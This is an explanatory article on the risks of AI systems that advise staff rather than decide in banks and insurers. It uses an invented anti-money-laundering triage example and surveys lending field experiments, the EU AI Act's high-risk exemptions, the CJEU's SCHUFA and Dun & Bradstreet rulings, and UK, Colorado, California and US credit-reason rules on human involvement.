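# AI that advises rather than decides in financial institutions: how its influence creates risk and who controls it

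## How an advisory AI system affects a decision

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) both to make decisions and to help their staff make them. Some banks' credit models approve or decline requests for credit cards and car loans. An advisory system instead gives its output to a person, who makes the formal decision. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives examples of both kinds in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The advisory examples include tools that draft credit assessments for loan approvers and tools that write up the findings of financial-crime investigations.

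Such tools do more than speed up clerical work. Abhishek Bali, chief executive of the financial-crime software supplier ZIGRAM, distinguishes automation, which makes an existing task faster, from risk assessment, in which the system produces a judgement. He makes this distinction in *AI is moving closer to the risk decision*, a FinTech Global trade-press article that describes AI as "the first analyst in the chain", with a person still making the decision and accountable for it. Most of the people quoted in the article sell such systems, but the arrangement they describe matches several cases that the Financial Stability Board collected from financial institutions.

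Influence-based risk is the chance of harm from what a system shows, ranks or escalates to a person, rather than from an action the system takes itself. The term is a description, not a supervisory category. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) sorts AI risks under headings such as data quality, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security, third-party dependence and consumer protection. It has no separate heading for influence on staff, but parts of that risk fall under several of the existing ones. For instance, over-reliance on automated output falls under human oversight, and unsuitable recommendations fall under consumer protection. The final version of the FSB's report came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report consists of 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight in proportion to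 an application's risks, complexity and autonomy.

### One alert, from data to outcome

Money-laundering checks show how such a system works in practice. Banks use software that monitors customers' payments and raises an alert when a pattern meets its criteria. An investigator then judges whether the bank should report the activity to the authorities. Many alerts are false positives, and RegTech Analyst's *Sensa hub reduces alert fatigue with AI case tools* attributes investigator fatigue and delayed action to the volume of alerts. EY's *Are alert backlogs hiding financial crime?* also describes rising alert volumes and limited investigator capacity. Both pieces promote a remedy, but the workload problem they describe explains why banks buy triage assistants. SymphonyAI's *Maximize investigator effectiveness* advertises one such product, which ranks high-risk alerts, "auto-hibernates" those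 it classes as known false positives, adds customer data to each alert and gives investigators an AI assistant that writes text.

Suppose a mid-sized bank rents an AI assistant that ranks alerts and drafts a summary of each. One alert concerns a furniture importer. Over three weeks, the firm deposited £80,000 in cash and sent nearly all of it to a foreign supplier it had never paid before.

The assistant works from data the bank supplies: payments, the customer's file and earlier alerts. The file is four years old and describes the importer as a shop with high cash takings. The importer has since moved most of its sales online, which makes the cash harder to explain, but nobody at the bank recorded the change. Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the software company COPLA, describes the same weakness in supplier records. He says in FinTech Global that a model working from an incomplete inventory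 produces confident output about a partial picture.

A statistical model computes a score from these data, here 58 out of 100, and a language model uses them to draft the summary. The summary describes a cash-intensive retailer with two earlier alerts, both closed without action, and deposits in line with the business on file. Generated text can also enter at other points. The consultancy EY describes an AI-supported investigation that starts with a new case, moves to a summary of the client's background and history, then to an analysis of transactions and a case narrative, and ends with the report.

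The score determines the alert's place in the queue. The importer's alert ranks 140th of the day's 400, and the team gets through about 150. If the score had been a little lower, nobody would have opened the alert that day. The cut-off is the score or rank below which nobody reviews a case. A bank may set it deliberately, or it may be wherever the investigators run out of time.

When an investigator does open the alert, the screen shows the score and the summary at the top. The list of payments and the date of the customer file are each on a separate tab. The investigator has an hour left and ten more alerts to review, sees nothing odd in a shop that banks cash, and closes the case. The investigator could instead have asked the importer for invoices, passed the case to a senior colleague, or rejected the system's recommendation, which practitioners call an override.

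As a result, the bank files no report. The closure also goes into the importer's record, so the next summary will show three earlier alerts closed without action. If the vendor or the bank later retrains the ranking on closed alerts, this one becomes an example of a harmless pattern. The Financial Stability Board warns of such loops, in which biased outcomes generate new data that shape later decisions and entrench the bias.

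### Showing, prioritising and escalating

The assistant influenced the investigator in more than one way. Showing means choosing what information reaches a person and in what form, such as putting the four-year-old description at the top of the screen. Prioritising means ordering cases so that staff review some sooner, or more closely, than others. Escalating means passing a case to a person, or to a more senior person, for review. RegTech Analyst's *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations* gives an example of escalating in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, in which an AI agent reads press coverage found by a search and passes the riskiest cases to staff.

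All of these routes also exist outside money-laundering checks. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that piloted a platform that combines news, research reports and internal knowledge to help corporate relationship managers prepare client proposals. Preparation time fell by about half, client dialogue roughly tripled, and the bank expected to extend the platform to some 3,500 managers. The managers still choose what to propose, but they choose from the material the platform gives them and may never consider an option missing from it. The bank's figures measure speed and volume, but not whether the proposals suited the clients. Some asset managers also automate the data collection and market analysis behind their investment advice, and unsuitable recommendations become more likely when a model relies on incomplete or outdated data.

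Fraud control provides an example of prioritising. Another bank in the Financial Stability Board's collection uses an AI agent to rate the severity of suspicious patterns and propose new rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. If the ratings also set the order of the analysts' work, a pattern with a low rating waits while losses from it continue. The bank reports that the agent has contributed to three quarters of its card-fraud rules, which is a considerable influence. Fraud losses also fell by more than 20 per cent in a year, but the case study has no comparison that would separate the agent's effect from that of other changes.

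The clearest case of escalating comes from credit. A regional bank uses machine learning to raise alerts about small-business borrowers whose cash flow shows early signs of trouble, and its staff contact them, perhaps to reschedule repayments. In 2022 the models picked out over 95 per cent of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty paying. However, a system can catch nearly every bad loan by raising a great many alerts, and the case study does not give the number of false ones. The bank also says that more than 80 per cent of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default, but it is not known how many would have recovered without a call. The alerts do determine who gets a call, so a struggling borrower without an alert may get no early help.

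Prioritising can have the same effect as escalating when there is more work than staff can handle. If the team reads the whole ranked list, the ranking changes only when each item is read. If the team reads only the top third, the ranking filters out the rest, even though the bank never decided to exclude anything.

### A wrong output and a wrong decision

The importer's alert could have been mistakenly closed for quite different reasons. The language model might have falsely written that the importer had paid the foreign supplier before. An investigator who believed this wrong output would have had an ordinary excuse for closing the alert.

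In the case above, every statement in the summary is true. The file describes a cash-heavy shop, the two earlier alerts ended without action, and the deposits fit the business on file. But the summary omits how old the file is and that the supplier is new. Even a complete summary would not guarantee a good decision. An investigator might treat the alert's middling rank as evidence of innocence, although the vendor built the score only to set the order of work. Or the system might correctly rank the alert first, and the investigator might still dismiss it after a morning of false alarms.

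The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal agencies in April 2026, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, including consequences of decisions people make based on model output. According to the guidance, even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply or misuse it. Using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty, as when staff treat a score meant for ordering their work as a judgment about the customer.

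The two failures need different tests. A tester can find the false sentence about the supplier by comparing the summary with the payment records, but this comparison will not detect the summary that is true but misleading. To find that failure, somebody has to look at what the investigator did with the summary, and preferably also at what another investigator does with the full file.

### Why accuracy alone does not measure the risk

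An obvious test of an advisory system is how often its output is right. For rare events this can be close to useless. If 20 of a week's 1,000 alerts deserve a report, a system that labels all 1,000 harmless is right 98 per cent of the time and finds nothing. It is more useful to count missed cases: those that deserved review or action and did not get it. But the number of missed cases is not a property of the system alone. In the simplest form,

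reports filed = deserving cases × share that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognises.

The share of deserving cases that reach a reviewer depends on the ranking and how far down the list the team gets. The share of these that the reviewer recognises depends on their skill, the time available for each alert and what the screen shows. The invented figures below apply this to the 20 deserving cases.

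| Arrangement | Alerts reviewed | Deserving cases reached | Share recognised | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking, full team | 200 | 18 | 90% | about 16 |
| Original ranking, half the team, same time per alert | 100 | 14 | 90% | about 13 |
| Original ranking, half the team, half the time per alert | 200 | 18 | 60% | about 11 |
| Better ranking, full team that leans on the summaries | 200 | 20 | 70% | 14 |

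The top three rows of the table have the same ranking, but the number of reports falls by a third between the best and the worst of them. In the bottom row, the ranking is perfect for the team's purposes because all 20 cases reach a reviewer, yet the bank files fewer reports than it did with the weaker ranking and more attentive staff. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, could produce a drop of this kind. The size of the drop in the table is an assumption, and the actual size would have to be measured.

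Accuracy still limits what any team can achieve, because investigators cannot recognise a case they never see, but it does not measure the result. A medium-sized commercial bank in the Financial Stability Board's report gives its loan approvers an assistant that extracts figures from small businesses' financial documents and drafts the credit narrative. Extraction was over 80 per cent accurate, and the assistant matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in all test cases. Approvers rated more than 70 per cent of the generated content as valuable reference material. Preparing a preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes, down from more than a day. None of these numbers measures whether the bank makes better loans. That depends partly on whether approvers check the extracted figures against the documents and whether the bank gives them time to do so.

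The Financial Stability Board asks firms assessing an AI system's risk to consider its reliability, as well as how feasible human oversight is and how heavily staff rely on the output.

### The functions that oversee such a system

Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence: the business that takes a risk, the independent functions that challenge it, and internal audit. According to the Financial Stability Board, the business may assess the expected results, controls and risks of each use of AI. The independent functions may keep a firm-wide view and make their own assessments, and internal audit may provide assurance in proportion to the stakes. The triage assistant does not quite fit this scheme, because at some banks the investigators who use such a tool work in compliance, which is part of the second line and is meant to challenge the business.

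Four functions have an obvious interest in the assistant. Model risk management keeps an inventory of the bank's quantitative models, monitors them, and arranges their validation. Validation is an independent assessment of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Model risk management would test whether the ranking puts the alerts that deserve a report near the top. Technology risk oversees the risk that software, infrastructure or changes to them will fail. It would check that every alert reaches the assistant and that someone approves each new release.

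The third-party risk team vets suppliers before the bank signs a contract and monitors them afterwards. It would ask what the vendor discloses about its model and how the bank would clear alerts if the service stopped. The compliance team checks that the bank meets its legal and conduct obligations. It would ask whether the bank still reports what it must and can justify its decisions to close alerts.

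The assistant does not fit neatly under any one of them. Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 was acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of US national banks, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks govern models, software and purchased services through separate processes, and that generative AI has features of all three. So does the triage assistant, which computes scores, runs the investigators' workflow and is provided under a supplier's contract. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to carry out tasks on its own), and leaves the rest to each bank's own governance. It may therefore apply to the assistant's ranking but not to the drafted summary on the same screen.

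A vendor's update can change an AI system's influence without any of these functions catching it. Bakas writes in FinTech Global that when a vendor updates its model, the firm's controls change without going through any change process. Some firms now write a right to notice and a new validation step into their contracts, usually after an unpleasant surprise. Suppose the vendor's next release shortens the summaries and drops the line on the customer's earlier alerts. Investigators then see less than they did the week before, even though the scores stay the same, the software runs without faults, and the vendor meets its contract.

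## The view that human review makes advisory AI less risky

The simplest reason to think an advisory system is less risky than an automated one is that a person can refuse its advice. If the bank's software froze accounts by itself, a wrong score could leave the furniture importer unable to pay its staff before anyone at the bank had looked at the case. If the same score goes to an investigator, the investigator spends perhaps half an hour on the false alarm and stops the error before it reaches the customer.

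A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. The importer's relationship manager may have visited the new warehouse and heard about the online shop, even though nobody updated the file. A reviewer who sees the same mistake three times in a week can report it, whereas an automated system keeps repeating it until somebody checks the results.

Another argument is that validators have limited time. A validator who spends two weeks testing a tool that tidies up meeting notes cannot spend that time testing the credit model. Heavy controls on every AI tool can therefore leave a bank less safe than controls that vary with the stakes. People who hold this view can accept that advisory systems may cause harm and still argue that such a system usually deserves a lower risk rating than an automated one doing the same job.

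The benefit of human review depends on whether the reviewer improves on the advice, not just on whether they have the authority to reject it. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides it in 10. If seven of the overrides correct an error and three replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, the errors fall from 10 to 6. If only three correct an error and seven introduce one, the errors rise to 14.

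### Weighing influence against consequence

A bank that wants to match its controls to the stakes needs a way to rate the risk of each use of AI. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a method that draws on an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. Under this method, risk arises when people use a system to answer a particular question, so the same model can receive different ratings in two departments.

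The rating has two parts. Model influence is the weight of the system's output relative to the other evidence behind the decision. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision based on that output. An assessor judges it by how severe and how likely the harm would be, and whether anyone would detect the error before it did damage. The two ratings combine as follows.

| Overall risk | Ratings that lead to it |
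|---|---|
| High | Influence and consequence both high |
| Medium-high | One of them high, the other medium |
| Medium | Both medium, or one high and the other low |
| Low-medium | One of them medium, the other low |
| Low | Influence and consequence both low |

Kandikatla and Radeljić apply the table to a model that recommends whether to approve a bank loan. They rate its influence as high because the output directly affects people's access to credit, and the consequence as high because a wrong decision can cause losses, regulatory penalties and breaches of fair-lending rules. The overall risk is therefore high, even though a loan officer has the final say.

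The triage assistant is harder to rate because its influence depends on whether one counts the alerts nobody opens. The consequence is high, since a missed money-laundering case is serious and may never come to light. On the day of the importer's alert, nobody opened about 250 of the 400 alerts, so the ranking alone settled what happened to them. Counting those, the influence is high and so is the risk. The influence looks medium, and the risk medium-high, if one considers only the alerts an investigator opens, because the investigator can also consult the payments and the customer file.

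A tool that finds the relevant passage of the lending policy for a credit officer belongs near the bottom of the table. Its influence is low because the officer reads the passage in the original and still has to assess the borrower. A wrong passage is also easy to notice, so the risk is low or low-medium.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of human oversight to the level of risk. At the highest level, they want a "human in command", who makes the decision and can suspend the system. At the middle level, they want a human in the loop, who approves each output before anyone uses it. At the lower levels, the system may run by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. The boundaries are not sharp, since the paper puts credit approval under human in command in its worked example and under human in the loop elsewhere. For fraud detection, it accepts monitoring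 alone. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn that putting a human in the loop of every AI system would be slow and burdensome, which supports the cost argument.

In this scheme, however, human review is mostly a response to risk. A reviewer lowers the risk rating only by bringing in other evidence, which reduces the weight of the system's output. A bank could easily count its reviewers twice, first to justify a low rating and then to justify giving them less time for each case because the rating is low.

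### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the same idea. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which in finance include evaluating people's creditworthiness, establishing their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system, usually its developer, exempt it if it meets one of several conditions. The reasoning is that such a system typically does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

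Having a person make the decision is not one of the conditions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission put out for consultation in May, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The Act already demands human oversight of every high-risk system, so the presence of a reviewer cannot show that a system is not one. What matters is the task that the provider intends the system to perform, and it must fit at least one of four descriptions:

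- **A narrow procedural task.** The system may turn documents into structured data, sort them into fixed categories or find duplicates. If it scores or ranks the material, or labels some of it as more useful, it is making a value judgement and no longer qualifies.
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** In a bank, this could mean making a finished credit memo clearer. A system that reaches a materially different result does not qualify.
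- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** The system may compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out inconsistencies. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without a proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** The system may supply general information, such as the legal provisions that apply. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive.

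The last point makes it harder to exempt a system on the grounds that it only advises. A lending assistant that recommends approval for a named applicant falls outside the preparatory condition, even if the loan officer is free to disagree. Splitting the assistant into small modules does not change this, because the Commission assesses modules together when their joint output materially influences a decision.

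Even a system that meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3) loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Consumer credit scoring does almost exactly this, so Article 6(3) rarely exempts credit-scoring systems.

Many financial systems escape the high-risk rules because Annex III does not cover them. A tool that assesses only companies, using their accounts and business data, does not evaluate a natural person. The Commission also treats a system that only monitors existing loans for early signs of distress as outside Annex III. The Act exempts systems whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud, even if the lender later uses the output in a credit assessment. It has no such exception for life and health insurance.

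The Commission does not regard anti-money-laundering systems as fraud detection, but they still fall outside the credit category unless the provider also intends them for assessing creditworthiness. The triage assistant would therefore probably not be high-risk under the Act. Having an investigator close the alerts does not affect this classification, and a fully automated version would be treated the same way under the credit category.

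The provider assesses whether its own system meets the conditions. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider must still document that assessment and register the exempted system in an EU database, although the registration form is now shorter. National authorities can ask for the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

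The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope (2026) notes. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

### Lighter treatment for low-risk uses

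US supervisors have reached a similar position on proportionality without listing uses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed it in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered on 7 July at an online event on the Financial Stability Board's consultation report. She had initiated that work as chair of one of that board's committees.

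Bowman wants financial institutions to specify how they use AI and whether that use is material to their business or to their legal and regulatory obligations. The answer should determine the type and intensity of the controls. Lower-risk uses should get "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch", and a small bank with simple tools should not have to copy the practices of a large one. Bowman also called for appropriate safeguards, especially for higher-risk applications, and asked for comments on where the proposed practices were too prescriptive and where they missed material risks.

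In a second speech that month, which the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised, Bowman said that some uses of AI, such as directly affecting credit decisions about individual customers, raise more substantial legal compliance challenges than others. For lower-risk uses, Bowman suggested that banks add to their existing risk-management frameworks.

Neither speech equates advisory AI with low risk. Under a materiality test, the triage assistant could easily count as material, because the bank relies on it to meet a legal duty to report. The policy tool probably would not. Bowman's argument supports lighter controls on the policy tool, but a bank would need separate evidence about its reviewers to extend those controls to the triage assistant.

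### When lenders could adjust the model

Lending offers some of the best evidence on whether people improve on a model's advice, because repayment later shows whether the person or the model was right. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports an early field experiment with suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. Detailed figures here come from the working-paper version, *Machine + Man* (2019).

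The 428 suppliers, whom the researchers call lenders, subscribed to a credit-information service called Credit2B. Its neural network predicted whether a customer would pay on time, gave a score from 0 to 100, and recommended a credit line. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended amount, with instructions to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half's screen did not change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

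The gap between the recommended credit line and the amount lent grew by 18 per cent more among lenders with the slider than in the control group. Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not extend more credit overall.

Over the next two months, the share of their customers' current balances that ran late also fell by 13 per cent more than in the control group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale, and orders grew by 68 per cent more.

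The improvement in payment came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, for which the model had little data. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. This fits the claim that reviewers help when they have information the model lacks. It also suggests that better data could shrink the reviewers' advantage.

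Discretion did harm in one group, customers for whom many lenders competed. With these customers, lenders who had the slider got worse payment results than the control group. They may have accepted the risk to win sales, but Costello and colleagues had order data only for each lender as a whole and could not check whether the extra orders came from these customers. The summary of the published version lists competitive markets among the settings where the slider's effects were more pronounced, but it does not separate payment from sales, so this result calls for some caution.

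The experiment measures the effect of giving lenders more discretion, over a short period and for interest-free trade credit. It does not compare people with a machine, because lenders in both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, and what they lent differed from the recommendation by 62 per cent on average. Credit2B did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They had not registered their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

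Human judgement has a more mixed record in other lending research. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones, where a human reviewer's help would be most wanted. The gap was also wider where underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment compares two ways of underwriting, so it does not measure what a person adds to a model's recommendation.

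*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It studies a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that has tried all three arrangements. People made the decisions until 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided with the AI's recommendation in front of them (slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, 2026). The officers add more profit when they collect and use soft information, which does not fit neatly into a database. A commentator's slides, *Discussion* (2026), give examples from the officers' written comments, such as family support, referrals and explanations of cash flow. The officers add less profit when their interests diverge from the company's. These findings come from one lender, but they agree with the slider experiment on the value of private information.

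How a lender asks its staff to use AI advice may also matter. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Lu discusses the work in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview published by the university's own ASU News. If such encouragement improves decisions, a lender does not get the full benefit of review just by having a loan officer make the final decision.

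### Reviewers who are able, informed and free to disagree

Human review can lower the risk only if reviewers can recognise bad advice in the time they have. The lending studies only partly test this, because they measure results across whole portfolios. Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice test it more directly.

Reviewers also need information of their own. The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly, and the Zhejiang loan officers gathered facts about theirs. An investigator who knows the importer only from the assistant's summary has nothing to check the summary against. Opening the payment list would help, but it takes time, and the investigator first needs some reason to doubt the summary.

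Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree in practice. Before they had the slider, some of the suppliers' credit staff had to follow the recommendation strictly, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Many also had to attach the Credit2B report to each loan approval. The slider changed the credit line in the report itself, so staff could use their judgement and still have the right paperwork. A bank can unintentionally discourage disagreement, for example by requiring a written reason for every override but none for accepting the advice.

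Reviewers who are free to override the AI also need suitable incentives. A loan officer who earns commission on each loan can use an override to approve a bad one. If the triage team's manager sets a daily target for closed alerts, an investigator who asks the importer for invoices falls behind colleagues who accept the AI's summary.

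## The view that strong influence amounts to a decision

People who hold this view say that if loan officers are free to disagree with a credit score but almost never do, the score amounts to a decision, which the officer's signature only records. Suppose a lender's staff sign every refusal themselves, but refuse 97 of every 100 applicants whose score falls below a certain line. An applicant below the line usually needs a higher score to get a loan, because appealing to the officer rarely works.

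Supporters of this view also argue that if legal protection depended on who signs, a firm could avoid the rules on automated decisions by paying somebody to click a button. The person who clicks may be unable to explain a score that another company calculated. A mistake in that company's model affects every lender that buys the score, whereas one officer's misjudgement affects only that officer's cases.

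### The SCHUFA judgment

The best-known legal version of the argument is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually name after SCHUFA, the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

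OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to order anything more, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

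The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating the score is already such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, it must significantly affect the person. On this condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding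 that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

The bank's reliance on the score therefore matters only for the third condition. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring, which involved no person, as the decision, and did not ask whether the bank's own decision was fully automated. Human review at the bank cannot change how SCHUFA produced the score, but it could be evidence that the bank does not rely heavily on the score.

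The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but would have no duty under Article 22 to tell OQ. The bank might have that duty but generally would not have the information. By classing the score as a decision, the court put the duty on SCHUFA, which could fulfil it. The scoring is then unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

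The judgment has limits as a general rule for advisory AI. The court never said what percentage of refusals would be enough. Its reasoning about the gap also depends on three parties being involved, whereas a bank that builds its own score both holds the information and deals with the customer. Lawyers can still argue that an in-house score with a determining role deserves the same treatment, but their case is weaker.

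Article 22 also protects only natural persons, and only against decisions that affect them. If the furniture importer in the earlier example is a company, it has no claim. It would also have no reason to complain, since the investigator's mistake was to close the alert about it. The people harmed by missed money laundering have no right to an explanation of the bank's ranking.

### The right to an explanation

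The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what a person can demand once a score counts as an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the referring court in Vienna, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

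The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because a customer could not readily understand them. The judges suggested that a national court might accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn that she would have passed if she had not missed a payment in March.

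A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). A bank that rents a scoring model therefore needs a contract that lets it reconstruct individual results. The vendor's general description may not be enough, since the dispute in Vienna was partly about a mismatch between the description and the result.

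EU legislators are now revising Article 22. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then moved away from the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, restored the prohibition. The May version, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

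The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The dispute is about when a firm may use solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA test addresses a different question, how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as such a decision, so it would probably survive either version.

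### How much influence is enough

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also drops the general prohibition on such decisions. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, it may be automated provided the firm informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

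Colorado has tried two tests. The first, in its 2024 AI law, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about consumers, including lending and insurance. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. That is a low bar, because almost any recommendation could alter an outcome.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed that replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. The state senate's majority leader, a sponsor of the bill, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024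 law* (2026).

Colorado's new AI law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes this as a more than trivial effect on the outcome, which can come from limiting, ranking, scoring or recommending. Consumers must receive notice beforehand. After an adverse outcome, the firm has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it, and the consumer can ask for meaningful human review.

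"More than trivial" still needs a definition, and the attorney general's office consulted on both a low and a high threshold. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower presumption of material influence, closer to the statute's wording (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Banking groups warned of possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations wanted stronger rules.

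California's rules on automated decision-making technology begin to bind firms on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as "vastly different". The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California's privacy act also exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, so much consumer-lending data falls outside the rules.

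| Rule | Influence that brings a system within it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | A lender draws strongly on another company's automated score | Prohibition with exceptions, and a right to an explanation |
| UK, 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement in the decision | Safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Colorado, 2024 law (replaced before it took effect) | The output assists the decision and could alter it | Duties to manage risk and inform consumers |
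| Colorado, 2026 law | The output has a more than trivial effect on the outcome | Notice, explanation and human review |
| California, privacy rules | The business decides without human involvement | Notice, access to information and, in many cases, an opt-out |

A loan officer might understand the score, spend ten minutes on each file, be free to depart from the recommendation, and refuse 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants. California's rules would not cover this lender's process, and it would probably pass the British test, since both depend largely on what the officer does. In Colorado, the score very likely has a material influence, however carefully the officer works. In the EU, if the score comes from an outside agency, the agency's calculation is probably itself a decision.

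### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law largely avoids the question of how much influence amounts to a decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies when a creditor refuses credit, whether a model, a person or both made the decision. The creditor must give an applicant who is refused a consumer loan the specific principal reasons, or at least notice of the right to ask for them. These reasons help applicants correct errors and make discrimination harder to hide.

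Under the regulation, a creditor cannot explain a refusal only by citing its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. "The AI recommended refusal" is therefore as inadequate as "your score was too low", because neither tells the applicant what counted against them.

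The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons given to the applicant must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes scoring and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band, where it neither approves nor rejects the applicant, and an officer refuses after further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.

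Suppose an applicant in the grey band has a short credit history and a recent late payment, which account for most of the middling score. The officer sees only the score, feels uneasy, refuses the application, and picks "insufficient income" from a menu of reasons. If income played no part in the refusal, the notice is wrong, even though a person made the decision and chose the reason. To give the actual reasons, the lender needs to know which factors lowered the score and how the officer interpreted them.

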